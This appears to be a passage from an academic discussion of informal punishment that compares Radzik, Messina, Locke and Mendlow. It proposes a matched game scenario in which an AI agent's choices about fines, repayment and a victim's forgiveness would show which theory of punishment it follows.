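Punishment can still go wrong when the punisher has no personal stake in the offence. Radzik's book on informal punishment, which Messina reviews in *Everyday Punishment*, warns that punishers may be mistaken about the offence, have ulterior motives or set off a disproportionate reaction, and bystanders can do all of these things. Radzik also requires that punishment aim at the offender's moral improvement. Messina objects that this gives too little weight to victims, since a serious offender may be too stubborn to improve and still deserve punishment for the victim's sake.

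Locke's distinction between punishment and reparation could reconcile much of this. In his account, everyone may punish, but only the injured person may claim repayment or waive it. An AI agent that followed this distinction would show no gap in fines and a large gap in claims for repayment. It could demand its user's 30 points back in full and leave any further penalty to someone without a stake. That would protect the user from exploitation without letting a possibly biased victim decide how much the offender should suffer.

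It would not satisfy Mendlow, who holds that calling the offender to account is itself the victim's prerogative. The matched test could separate the two positions by adding a version in which C, after the theft, tells B that she forgives him and does not want him punished. An agent following Locke would let C give up her claim to the points but might still fine B, because the offence concerns everyone. An agent that gave victims priority would take C's wishes into account and might drop the fine.
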